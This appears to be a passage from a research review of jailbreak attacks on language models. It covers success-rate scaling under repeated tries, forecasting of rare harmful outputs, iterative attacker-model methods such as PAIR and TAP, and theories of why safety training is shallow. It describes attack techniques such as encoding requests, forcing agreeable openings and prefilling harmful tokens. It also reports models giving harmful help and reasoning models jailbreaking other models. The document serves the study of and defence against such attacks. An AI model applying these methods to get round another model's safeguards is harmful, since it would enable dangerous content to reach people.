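
The Beta method was tested on GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 8B with three attacks and two judges. From 100 tries per request, it predicted the success rate after 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. A simpler method, which uses the observed share of successes on each request as its true $p_i$, had an average error of 12.0 points. It underestimates the rate because it treats a request with no success in 100 tries as one that can never succeed. For random text changes against GPT-4.1 mini, the true rate was 93% according to one judge, while the Beta method predicted 89% and the simpler method 77%.

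The same experiments show why comparing attacks at a single budget can mislead. Against GPT-4.1 mini, random text changes did worse on the first try than ADV-LLM, a model trained to write adversarial suffixes, but overtook it by the fifteenth. After 1,000 tries, they led by 93% to 75%. An attack with a larger $\alpha$ will eventually overtake one with a smaller $\alpha$, however far behind it starts. (The paper remarks at one point that a small $\alpha$ means fast growth, but its own formula implies the opposite.)

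A developer might also want to know how many tries an attacker would need to reach a given success rate. For random text changes on Llama 3.1 8B, Feng and colleagues predicted that reaching 95% would take 466 tries, and it took 484. They based that forecast on 200 tries per request, so they were extrapolating to only about 2.3 times as many. Longer forecasts are fragile because the predicted number of tries depends on $1/\alpha$. Going from 80% to 95% means cutting the share of unbroken requests from 20% to 5%, which takes 32 times as many tries if $\alpha$ is 0.4 but about 100 times as many if it is 0.3.

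### The dispute over the shape of the curve

Not everyone accepts that the power law continues. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, added adversarial text to each request, using GCG or another automated method, and then sampled many replies. Without the added text, failures declined as a power law. With it, the decline on weaker models such as Llama 3.2 3B eventually became exponential:

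$$1-\text{ASR@}N \approx C\,N^{-\nu}e^{-\mu N}.$$

The exponential term appears when even the safest requests have some minimum chance of producing harmful help. If that minimum is 0.1%, the term cuts failures by only about 10% at 100 tries, but by 63% at 1,000 and by a factor of more than 20,000 at 10,000. On a stronger model, which Halder and colleagues call GPT-Turbo-4.5, the power law still held with the added text. They conclude that the curve's shape depends on how strong the attack is relative to the model's safety training.

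Biroli explains the exponential part differently. Any finite list has a hardest request, and once the attack has succeeded on the others, only that one is left. The average failure rate must then fall exponentially, because the failure rate for a single request does. In the three-request example, nearly all the remaining failure beyond about 1,000 tries comes from the 0.1% request. Adding a fourth request at 0.01% would change the table.

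To check this, Biroli drew random subsets of different sizes from a list of 400 AdvBench requests. The smaller the subset, the sooner its curve turned exponential, as expected if the change came from running out of requests.

The experiments by Halder and colleagues don't clearly rule this out. Adversarial text raises the chance of success, so an attack that uses it should succeed on the hardest request on the list sooner. Requests outside the list could help separate the two explanations. If the model has a minimum chance of failure on every request, none will survive many tries, but if the list just didn't include harder requests, there may be some that would.

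Biroli also rejects the fixed power law, and proposes instead that difficulty follows a roughly log-normal distribution, meaning that the logarithm of $p_i$ follows a bell curve. Extremely hard requests are then rarer than under a Beta distribution, and the exponent rises slowly as the number of tries grows. On one small Qwen model, the measured exponent rose from 0.1 at two tries to above 2 at a few hundred. A forecast that holds the exponent fixed would underestimate success, which could explain why the forecasts by Hughes and colleagues were too low for the models that ended with high success rates.

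The study tested five small open models, two Qwen models on 400 AdvBench requests and the other three models on 100. Only these two Qwen models went through the longest trial, in which Biroli fitted the formulas to at most 100 variants per request and compared their predictions with results from 10,000 variants. The new formula typically predicted the unbroken share to within a factor of about 1.2, while the Beta formula was off by factors of about 1.7 and 2. With stricter judging, the new formula remained accurate, but a plain power law was sometimes off by up to a factor of 20. The new formula also did better on requests left out of the fit.

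This is good evidence that the exponent drifts, at least on these two models. It is not yet an efficient way to forecast, because Biroli collected 30,000 replies per request, 300 for each of the 100 variants, to predict the result of 10,000 attempts. The longest forecasts also relied on noise inside the model rather than on changes to the text that a customer could make.

The disagreement also matters less for an average success rate than the factors suggest. On the smaller Qwen model, the Beta formula and the new one were equally accurate up to about 300 tries. By the time their accuracy differed, less than 0.1% of the expected failures remained. The choice of formula matters more when a developer cares about a few very hard requests, because those determine the shape of the curve at large $N$.

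### Failures too rare to appear in a test

A model may pass a developer's pre-release test and still misbehave when the public sends it billions of messages. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give the example of a model that is likely to comply with a harmful request for one prompt in a hundred million. A test of a million prompts would probably include no such prompt, but ten billion prompts from users would include about a hundred. Simulating ordinary use does not solve the problem. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that OpenAI's simulation of deployment also cannot reliably measure a behaviour that is rare enough.

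Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, propose measuring how close each prompt came to causing a failure. A prompt that gets a refusal may still have a one in a million chance of getting harmful help, which they call its elicitation probability. For another refused prompt, the chance may be one in a thousand. An ordinary test records both prompts as safe, but the difference between them helps predict failures in a larger set of prompts.

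Their method concentrates on the prompts most likely to work. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds, which is roughly what the best of $n$ prompts would achieve. Results from the mathematics of extreme values suggest that, for many distributions,

$$-\log Q(n) \approx c\,n^{-d}.$$

The researchers estimate $c$ and $d$ from the ten highest probabilities in the test and extend the curve. Suppose the best of 100 prompts has a one in a million chance of working and the best of 1,000 has a one in 100,000 chance. The formula predicts a chance of about one in 15,000 for the best of 10,000 prompts and one in 3,000 for the best of 100,000.

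Jones and colleagues had a model write prompts asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, then tested the prompts on Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

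A prediction that is off by a factor of ten is still useful when the alternative is a test result of zero. The main weakness is that most of the experiments, to save computing time, measured the probability that the model would write one particular sentence or keyword, which is a rough stand-in for useful help. A smaller experiment sampled full replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether a telltale keyword appeared anywhere in them. In that experiment, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the best prompt would work more than half the time.

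Their forecasts also require the test prompts to resemble those that users will send. Schwarzer and Niekum show that forecasts can be too low when a rare kind of prompt is missing from the test. They gave eleven language models real user prompts marked as toxic and tried to forecast the highest chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven, in one example by a factor of about 60. Schwarzer and Niekum suggest training models to make their rare failures easier to forecast. This worked in their experiments, but mostly on artificial tasks such as keeping a password secret.

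Someone with access to a model's internals can also measure a very small probability directly. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, first make an altered copy of the model that is more willing to give harmful help. They sample replies from the copy and correct for the alteration. If $p(y \mid x)$ and $q(y \mid x)$ are the probabilities that the original and the copy give to a reply $y$, and $G$ is the judge's verdict, then the original's chance of giving harmful help is

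$$p_{\text{harm}}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[\frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}\,G(x,y)\right].$$

If the copy is 1,000 times more likely than the original to write a certain harmful reply, that reply counts as one thousandth of a reply in the estimate. Statisticians call this importance sampling. Angell and colleagues used it to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 replies. An outside tester working through a normal interface cannot use this version, because it requires changing the model's internal activity.

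They also found that harmless-looking rewrites of a request could change the probability of harmful help by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one wording may be far off for another.

### What extrapolation cannot show

None of these curves can establish that an attack will eventually work on a given request. Under a Beta or log-normal distribution, each attempt has a chance above zero of working, whatever the request, so the forecast always climbs towards 100%. If the attack could never work on some requests, the true curve would level off below 100%. Hughes and colleagues suggest that Best-of-N may eventually work on any request, but say that confirming this would require testing with many more attempts.

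Some replies can have exactly zero chance of appearing, even though a language model gives every token some probability, because many systems discard the least likely tokens before drawing one. A tiny chance would also be effectively zero, since no attacker can make a trillion tries.

Testing can only put an upper limit on the chance that a try succeeds. If 10,000 independent tries all fail, the chance per try is probably below about 0.03%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that limit, another 10,000 tries would have a 95% chance of at least one success. But the same result would also be unsurprising if the chance per try were a thousand times lower, or zero.

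Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests 10,000 times each to five open models, without changing the wording. On Llama 3.1 8B, 74% of the requests got harmful help at least once, compared with 1.6% when the model gave a single reply made of the most likely tokens. On Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to only 18%. The other 82% had no recorded success, and random changes to their wording might or might not have worked.

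A judge's mistakes can make a secure model look vulnerable. If a judge wrongly counts one refusal in 1,000 as a success, 63% of the requests that the model always refuses will be recorded as successes after 1,000 tries each, and nearly all of them after 10,000. In the Llama 2 experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, the 50% success rate came from the strictest of three automated judges. The rate was 80% with a trained classifier and 100% with a check for refusal phrases, which leaves no further increase to forecast.

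Such mistakes can change the apparent shape of the curve, so some of what looks like a property of the model may come from the judge. A judge that sometimes flags harmless replies gives every request a minimum chance of "success", which is the condition under which failures fall exponentially. In Biroli's study, a blind human check found that only 14% of the replies flagged by the main judge were harmful, compared with 79% for a stricter judge. On the smaller Qwen model, the curve became exponential after about 100 tries with the main judge, but was still not exponential after 10,000 with the stricter one.

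A forecast applies to one attack on one model with one set of safeguards. If the provider retrains the model or adds a filter, every $p_i$ may change, and the old curve can't predict the new values. If the provider suspends an account after a run of suspicious messages, the attempts are no longer independent, and the attacker may never reach the number of attempts in the forecast. An attacker can also make the attempts dependent by learning from each refusal to improve the next prompt, and Biroli excludes such attacks from the proposed formula.

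## What changes when the attacker learns from the model's replies?

Best-of-N checks each reply for success and otherwise ignores it. But a refusal may include a reason, and a partial answer may show that the last prompt nearly worked. Since 2023, researchers have used a second language model to read the replies and write the next prompt.

This breaks the assumption behind the scaling formulas, which is that every attempt on a request has the same chance of success. Let $p_b$ be the chance that attempt $b$ succeeds when all the earlier ones have failed. The chance of at least one success in $N$ attempts is then

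$$1 - \prod_{b=1}^{N}(1-p_b).$$

If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, an attacker who makes up to ten attempts has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once. If the attacker instead learns enough from each failure to add two percentage points to the next attempt's chance, the overall chance rises to 69%.

### A loop of three models

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known attack of this kind, Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR). An attacker model receives a harmful request and writes a prompt meant to get the target model to fulfill the request. The target replies, and a judge decides whether the reply counts as harmful help. If it doesn't, the attacker model receives its prompt, the reply and the verdict, reasons about how to improve the prompt, and writes a new one. The target receives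 each prompt without any record of the earlier attempts.

Chao and colleagues tried PAIR on 100 harmful requests, with at most 90 queries each. It succeeded on 88% of requests to Vicuna 13B, 73% to Gemini Pro, 51% to GPT-3.5 and 48% to GPT-4. Successful attacks on these models took 10 to 33 queries on average, while GCG used about 256,000 per request on the open models. PAIR succeeded far less often against the most heavily safety-trained models of the time, with rates of 4% on Llama 2, 3% on Claude Instant and 0% on Claude 2.1.

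The true rates may have been higher. Chao and colleagues chose a judge that rarely mistook a harmless reply for a harmful one, but in a trial on 100 examples it missed 47% of the replies that human experts considered jailbreaks.

### Branching and pruning

PAIR revises one prompt at a time, though it can run many separate conversations at once. Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, let each prompt have several successors. Their method, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), works in rounds:

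1. The attacker model writes several revisions of each surviving prompt.
2. An evaluator model discards any revision that no longer asks for the harmful information.
3. The program sends the remaining prompts to the target, and the evaluator scores the replies.
4. If none has succeeded, the program keeps the highest-scoring prompts for the next round.

The table compares the two attacks on the same 50 requests, with GPT-4 as the judge. The query counts are averages per request and cover only queries to the target.

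| Target | PAIR success | PAIR queries | TAP success | TAP queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 60% | 40 | 90% | 29 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 44% | 47 | 84% | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 40 | 94% | 16 |
| Gemini Pro | 81% | 11 | 96% | 12 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 24% | 55 | 60% | 116 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 60 | 4% | 66 |

Mehrotra and colleagues tested which parts of TAP helped by removing them one at a time in attacks on GPT-4 Turbo. Without branching, the success rate fell from 84% to 48%, even though they repeated that version 40 times. Without the check for off-topic prompts, the success rate fell from 84% to 72% and the attack needed more than twice as many queries. Off-topic prompts used up queries and could take the place of useful ones in the next round.

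TAP's prompts are readable text, and many of them also work on some other models, whereas successful Best-of-N prompts often fail on a second try against the same model. Of 42 TAP prompts that had worked on GPT-4 Turbo, 34 also worked on GPT-4o and 31 on Gemini Pro, but only 6 worked on Claude 3 Opus and none on Llama 2.

### What the attacker pays instead

Reducing queries to the target requires more calls to other models. For each prompt that TAP sends, the attacker model writes the prompt, and the evaluator checks its topic and then scores the reply. That makes at least three extra calls per query, plus the calls for prompts that the evaluator discards. PAIR needs two extra calls per query, one to the attacker model and one to the judge.

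This trade is worthwhile when queries to the target risk a suspended account, but less so when they are cheap and unmonitored. In the comparison by He and colleagues, TAP did better than Best-of-N after five queries but worse after 100. Attacks cost little either way in 2023, when an average PAIR attack on Vicuna took 34 seconds and cost about three cents.

The attack's success also depends on which model is the attacker. With Vicuna 13B as the target, Chao and colleagues had an 88% success rate using the open-weight model Mixtral as the attacker and 78% using another copy of Vicuna. The rate was only 69% with GPT-3.5, the largest of the three by their figures. They suspected that this was due to GPT-3.5's own safety training and its difficulty keeping to the required output format.

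### How much does the feedback help?

Learning from the model's replies changes less than the attack's design suggests, at least in the published results. Chao and colleagues found that PAIR was most likely to succeed on the first or second query of a conversation, and that very long conversations got stuck in repetition. They therefore spread their queries over many short conversations, which is close to sampling with much better prompts.

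The attacker model may still be learning from replies when its success rate falls, because the requests that remain are harder, as in Best-of-N. But some successes don't depend on feedback. Franco's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), the red-team study of Claude models cited in earlier sections, counted TAP's successes by round. For both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, slightly more than half came in the first round, before the attacker model had seen any replies.

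In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested the judge's contribution by running PAIR with the same attacker model and judges ranging from weak to strong. Stronger judges were better at picking out the most promising prompt, but the success rate hardly changed when a success from any of the 25 prompts written for each request counted. This suggests that the judge's score did little to improve the attacker model's later prompts. The target's replies may still have helped, because the attacker model saw them whichever judge was used.

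An attacker can therefore use a cheaper judge inside the loop. The quality of the model that writes the prompts seems to matter far more.

### Reasoning models as attackers

In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) used four reasoning models, which plan at length before they write, as attackers. Each received one set of instructions and a harmful goal, then held a ten-turn conversation with the target without further human help. Unlike in PAIR, the target's input included the whole conversation, so the attacker could begin with harmless messages and escalate.

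Each attacker tried 70 requests on each of nine targets. Three judge models scored every reply from 0 to 5, with 5 reserved for detailed guidance that a layperson could follow. The headline success rate of 97% means that 68 of the 70 requests got a top-scoring reply in at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target. The chance of success in any one pairing was much lower.

Success rates varied widely between attackers. DeepSeek-R1 got the top score from at least one target on 90% of requests, Grok 3 Mini on 87% and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 71%. Qwen3 235B did so on only 13%, often because it revealed its plan to the target or lost track of its role as the attacker. Success rates varied even more between targets. At least one attacker got the top score from DeepSeek-V3 on 90% of requests and from GPT-4o on 61%, but from Claude 4 Sonnet on only 3%, or two requests.

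Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that reasoning ability is essential to the attack. In their control experiment, DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason in this way, followed the same instructions and obtained the top score in only 4 of 900 replies. A test of one non-reasoning model is weak evidence for a general claim, and Qwen3 235B reasons but still failed, so reasoning is not enough by itself.

Hagendorff and colleagues also describe the attack as accessible to non-experts. Yet the attacker models did not seem able to jailbreak the target when given only a brief order to do so. The instructions that worked came from extensive testing, and the researchers have kept them private. So the attack still takes some expertise, but once one person has written instructions that work, others can use them without that expertise.

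The attackers' own safety training interfered too. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes withdrew from the conversation after identifying what it had obtained as harmful. The researchers also tested a simple defence, a fixed reminder attached to every incoming message that told the target to refuse if the conversation had turned harmful. With the reminder in place, DeepSeek-R1 got the top score in only 5 of 900 replies. The researchers did not measure how many harmless conversations the reminder would disrupt.

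### The capability gap

Four attackers are too few to show how success changes with the attacker's skill. Panfilov and colleagues tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs, drawn from 22 attackers and 29 targets. They first trained the attackers not to refuse, so that refusals would not be mistaken for a lack of ability. They then ran several attacks on each pair, including PAIR and TAP, using 50 requests and up to 25 prompts per request, and counted only the best attack.

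The judge came from *HarmBench* (2024), which counts a reply as a success if the model clearly tried to do what the request asked. Malicious code that doesn't run still counts. The results therefore measure how often the model attempted the requests more than how useful its replies were.

Panfilov and colleagues measured general capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. An attacker's average success rate rose almost linearly with its exam score. The link was strongest for social-science subjects such as psychology and weaker for science and engineering. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that persuasive skill explains this, although a correlation with exam results can't establish it.

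For a given target, what counted was the gap between the two models. If $a$ is the attacker's exam score and $t$ the target's, both as fractions, the gap is

$$\delta = \log\frac{a}{1-a} - \log\frac{t}{1-t},$$

and the success rate follows an S-shaped curve:

$$\log\frac{\text{ASR}}{1-\text{ASR}} = k\delta + b.$$

The median values across targets were $k = 1.73$ and $b = -0.79$. With these values, an attacker as capable as its target succeeds on 31% of requests. An attacker that scores 62% on the exam succeeds on about 7% of requests to a target that scores 82%. If the two models switch roles, the rate is about 73%.

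A curve fitted only to Qwen2.5 targets also predicted results fairly well for closed reasoning models from OpenAI and Google, which were more capable than any of the attackers. Panfilov and colleagues use the general curve to forecast that human testers will find it increasingly hard to jailbreak new models. They model a person as an attacker with a fixed exam score of about 90%. But people learn from one target to the next and share what works, so the forecast may underestimate them. In the formula, a rise from 90% to 95% on the exam also counts for about as much as one from 62% to 77%, so small errors in the scores of very capable models could shift the forecast considerably.

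Some models don't fit the curve. Four early Llama models resisted attack much better than their exam scores implied, probably because of unusually heavy safety training, which also made Llama 2 refuse some harmless requests. The survey *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024) describes small models trained specifically to find jailbreaks. Some with only a billion parameters jailbroke much larger models. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that their measure would miss this kind of specialised skill, though they cite evidence that such attackers often do poorly against newer targets.

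### Do stronger models help attackers more than defenders?

By this formula, the success rate stays the same if the attacker and the target improve by the same amount. But a released model may stay unchanged while attackers improve. A developer could release a model that resists every available attacker and find a year later that a new open-weight model jailbreaks it easily.

Hagendorff and colleagues use the term "alignment regression" for a similar process, in which more capable models get better at undermining the safety training of others. Their results support this claim for weakly protected targets, but they are poor evidence that new models are getting easier to break, since Claude 4 Sonnet resisted nearly all of the same attackers' attempts. Neither study measured the amount of resources a successful attack takes as attackers improve, so it remains open whether that amount is falling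 faster than targets are getting safer.

Newer models have mostly done better against a fixed set of attacks. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) tested 121 models and scored each out of 100 for resistance to jailbreaks. GPT-4o scored 51 and GPT-5 scored 90. Claude rose from 71 (version 3.5) to 99 (version 4.5), and Grok from 47 (version 3) to 73 (version 4).

General capability does not explain these scores. Gemini 3 ranked second overall but scored only 70 for jailbreak resistance, while Qwen3.5 9B, a far smaller model, scored 99. Deniz and colleagues conclude that, for models above a modest size, the developer's approach to safety training matters more than scale. They also found that models with higher jailbreak scores tended to refuse more harmless requests, so the higher scores may partly reflect general caution.

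Because the jailbreak score averages three tests, it can hide a model's weakness to attacks that learn from its replies. Two of the tests use prompts fixed in advance, either manipulative templates or requests in code, and only the third uses PAIR. A model that blocked every fixed prompt but never blocked PAIR would still score 67.

### Feedback attacks on the Claude models of 2026

Franco, who heads the AI security lab at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, measured each kind of attack separately. The study used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, with an open-weight Qwen model, its refusals removed, as the attacker. The table shows how often each attack succeeded. A dash means Franco did not run that attack.

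| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| PAIR (part of the list only) | 7.7% | 4.7% | – |
| One persuasive rewrite, no feedback | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | – |

For TAP, each attempt is a complete search on one request, so 5.0% is a share of requests, not of individual queries. The searches were short. Franco's settings allow about two dozen queries per request under the original algorithm's rules, whereas Mehrotra and colleagues averaged 116 against Claude 3 Opus. Longer searches might succeed more often, although the early successes suggest that each extra round helps less.

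Fixed disguises, such as encoding the request or wrapping it in a standard role-play, have almost stopped working on these models, but a new argument written for the specific request still sometimes works. In all, Franco counted 1,315 harmful replies from Opus 4.8, 620 from Fable 5 and 1,282 from Fable 5.1. The Fable 5.1 count comes from only two of the four attacks.

These totals depend on how the replies were judged. A first model flagged possible successes, and a panel of five models from different companies reviewed them. A reply counted if at least four of the five called it harmful. The panel confirmed only 15.5% of the replies the first model flagged in PAIR's attacks on Opus 4.8. With TAP and the persuasive rewrites combined, the rate for Fable 5 is 2.7% under the four-judge rule. It would be 4.5% if one judge were enough and 0.8% if all five had to agree.

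Franco read a sample of confirmed replies from Fable 5.1 and found that about a fifth began with a refusal or a warning, then gave the requested content anyway. In one, the model declined to help with emotional abuse, then listed the tactics as things "to recognise". Such a reply could be a jailbreak or a decent answer, depending on the detail. Nobody has checked the panel's verdicts by hand on a large scale.

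The totals also mix very different harms, from insults and bad financial advice to malware. On cybersecurity requests, TAP and the persuasive rewrites together succeeded 9.2% of the time against Opus 4.8, 0.3% against Fable 5 and 1.2% against Fable 5.1. On requests about psychological manipulation, Fable 5.1 gave harmful help in 45.6% of attempts.

Fable 5 led partly because it returned an empty reply to 44% of the attempts, compared with 24% for Fable 5.1 and 9% for Opus 4.8. When Franco counted only the attempts that got a reply, TAP's success rates were similar, at 9.7% for Fable 5, 10.1% for Opus 4.8 and 12.1% for Fable 5.1. Franco takes this to mean that Fable 5 is not much harder to break once it replies. That may be so, but an empty reply gives an attacker nothing, so the lower success rate across all attempts is the relevant figure for judging the risk of the product as tested.

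The gap in resistance to persuasion remained. Among attempts that got a reply, a single persuasive rewrite worked about 14 times as often on Fable 5.1 as on the older Fable 5. Some of this difference may come from a stronger attacker, because Franco used a newer Qwen model for the tests on Fable 5.1 and has not rerun the earlier tests with it. But a stronger attacker should have raised all the success rates, and TAP's rate on child-safety requests fell from 10.2% on Fable 5 to 5.5% on Fable 5.1. Franco therefore stands by the finding that Fable 5.1 is less resistant to persuasion, but not by the size of the difference.

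## Why does safety training leave these openings?

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two causes for these weaknesses. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can set one aim against the other, as when a persuasive rewrite gives the model a reason to help. The second is mismatched generalisation. Pre-training covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can have skills that its refusals don't cover, such as reading a request whose spelling has been scrambled.

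### When helpfulness competes with refusal

Wei and colleagues tested the first cause on 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing. GPT-4 gave harmful help on 22% of the requests when they added an instruction to begin the reply with an agreeable phrase, and on 6% when they added an instruction to open with a neutral greeting instead. Another instruction, which ruled out the usual wording of a refusal, worked on 25% of requests, while a version with the rules reversed never worked. The content of the instruction therefore mattered, as the theory predicts, although the gap between 22% and 6% is only five requests.

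Later stages of training can also weaken refusals. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) attacked Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, at four points in its training, with ten queries per request. PAIR succeeded on every request to the base model. Its success rate fell to 42% after the model was trained on example replies, then rose to 75% after training on preferences between replies and 79% after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The later stages may have rewarded helpfulness at the expense of refusal, but the experiment did not isolate the reason.

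### When skills spread further than refusals

To test the second cause, Wei and colleagues wrote the requests in a standard computer encoding. GPT-4 gave harmful help on 34% of them and Claude v1.3 on 38%. The weaker GPT-3.5 mostly couldn't read the encoding, so the attack seldom worked on it. The more capable models had an opening that the weaker one lacked, since each new skill gives safety training more to cover. Wei and colleagues therefore argued that scale alone would not solve the problem.

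Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, using a simple code that swaps letters. They put examples of the code in the prompt and compared how well the models' skills and refusals carried over to it. Gemini 3 Flash lost at most about seven percentage points on three tests of knowledge and reasoning, but its rate of harmful replies rose from 2% to 43%. Claude 4 Sonnet's rate rose from 0% to 12%.

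GPT-4.1 mini, which learned the code through further training, went from 13% to 74%. That result is harder to interpret because about a tenth of the training data was harmful examples written in the code. Li and colleagues report that a gap can also appear after training on harmless examples alone.

These experiments support the earlier suggestion that random misspelling works because safety training contains few harmful requests in that form. They don't prove it, because scrambled English is much closer to ordinary text than a new code is. Wei and colleagues also acknowledged that they could confirm their two causes only indirectly, because they couldn't see how closed models were trained. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called these two causes a prominent hypothesis and said the reasons for failure were not understood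 well enough.

### Refusals that depend on the first few words

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) examined which part of a reply safety training affects. Llama 2 7B began 96% of its replies to 330 harmful requests with one of two stock phrases. The researchers then started the replies of the base model, which has had no safety training, with the opening words of a refusal. Its rate of harmful replies fell from 69% to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase. A base model can already continue a refusal, so safety training may need to teach it little more than how to begin one.

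Qi and colleagues found signs that training takes this shortcut. The base and safety-trained models gave very different probabilities to the first few tokens of a harmful answer, but the difference was much smaller for later tokens. When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained Llama 2 went on to give harmful help 42% of the time, rising to 57% when they supplied 40 tokens.

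The probability of a harmful reply $h$ to a request $x$ has two parts:

$$p(h \mid x) = p(h_1 \mid x)\; p(h_2, h_3, \dots \mid x, h_1).$$

Training can make a harmful reply unlikely by lowering only the probability of its first token. Suppose it cuts that probability to one in 1,000 but leaves a 90% chance that the model continues once it has started. A single attempt then almost never works, but 1,000 attempts have about a 59% chance of at least one success. Qi and colleagues similarly argue that repeated sampling works because it eventually produces a reply that doesn't start with a refusal.

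*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) offers a reason why safety training would concentrate on the first few words of a refusal. A training example changes a model most where the model predicts the example badly. Given the first few words of a refusal, the base model already predicts the rest fairly well, so training on the later words changes it little. The paper's proof assumes that the model becomes almost certain of the later words, but in the two Llama models measured, the probability of each later word levelled off at around 0.5, so the assumption holds only loosely.

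Lyu and colleagues also show that protecting the opening of a reply is not enough. They inserted a short harmful passage in the middle of a refusal and asked the model to continue, and it could switch to harmful help even after a long refusal. Ordinary customers usually can't edit a model's reply this way, but a reply that starts with a refusal can still end harmfully without such editing. Franco found this in the Fable 5.1 replies that began by declining and then gave the content anyway.

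A model's internal activity may indicate harm more reliably than its words do. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that simple classifiers could detect harm from this activity at the special tokens that mark the start of the model's turn. The signal became clearer when the researchers inserted those tokens further into a harmful reply. If so, the model has information it could use to stop, but its training has not taught it to do so.

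All this evidence comes from a limited set of models, most of them small and open. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that such studies are consistent with shallow safety training in the models tested but do not establish it for models in general.

### Why unlikely replies remain possible

A common form of reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards good replies and penalises the model for moving too far from where it started. If training reached the best possible balance between the two, the new probability of a reply $y$ would be

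$$p_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\; p_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\; e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}.$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. A very low reward makes the exponential tiny but never zero, so any reply that was possible before training stays possible afterwards. Real training only approximates this balance, but the formula shows why lowering a probability is easier than reducing it to zero.

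Repeated attempts exploit whatever probability of a harmful reply remains after safety training. Sending the same request again gives the model another chance to produce one, while varying the request can also find wordings on which training lowered that probability less. Biroli found that, with random noise, the base version of Qwen2.5 7B gave replies flagged as harmful about half the time. The chat version resisted much better, but most of its refusals still gave way eventually. The exact rates mean little, because Biroli adjusted the amount of noise and the main judge flagged many harmless replies.

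In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) argue that this leftover probability sets a minimum rate of harmful output. When they added increasingly strong filters to several models, the rate fell, then levelled off above zero. However, they identified harm by looking for keywords, so some of the replies they counted as harmful could have been harmless ones that contained those words.

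### A proof that some prompt will work

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, went further and proved that, under certain assumptions, a prompt exists that brings back any behaviour training has made unlikely but not impossible. They treat the model as a mixture of a badly behaved part $P_-$, which has a small weight $w$, and a well-behaved part $P_+$:

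$$P = w\,P_- + (1-w)\,P_+.$$

The proof makes three assumptions:

1. The weight $w$ is above zero.
2. Text written by the bad part stays distinguishable from text written by the good part, by at least a fixed amount $D$ per sentence, however long the text gets.
3. The bad part behaves badly on average after any prompt.

A prompt $s$ changes the balance between the two parts in the same way that evidence changes the odds of a hypothesis:

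$$\frac{\text{new weight of } P_-}{\text{new weight of } P_+} = \frac{w}{1-w}\times\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}.$$

Each sentence typical of the bad part multiplies the odds by about $e^{D}$. If $\varepsilon$ is how close the whole model's behaviour score must come to the worst level the bad part guarantees, a prompt with the following number of sentences is enough:

$$\frac{1}{D}\left(\log\frac{1}{w} + \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \log 4\right).$$

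With $w$ at one in a billion, $D = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the prompt is about five sentences long. If better training made the bad part a million times rarer, the prompt would be about eight sentences long. Making bad behaviour much less likely therefore adds little to the length of the prompt.

The first assumption is plausible for much of today's training, for the reasons given above. The other two are much stronger. For example, training a model to recover after harmful text might make the two parts no longer distinguishable, and then the guarantee would not apply.

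Wolf and colleagues couldn't extract a bad part from a real model, so they trained a copy of Llama 2 13B to be disagreeable and used it as a stand-in. Roughly three sentences of the copy's text made the original model behave disagreeably, which is close to what the theory predicted. But they tested agreeableness and attitudes to immigration, where mostly tone and opinion have to change, while instructions for making a weapon also have to be correct.

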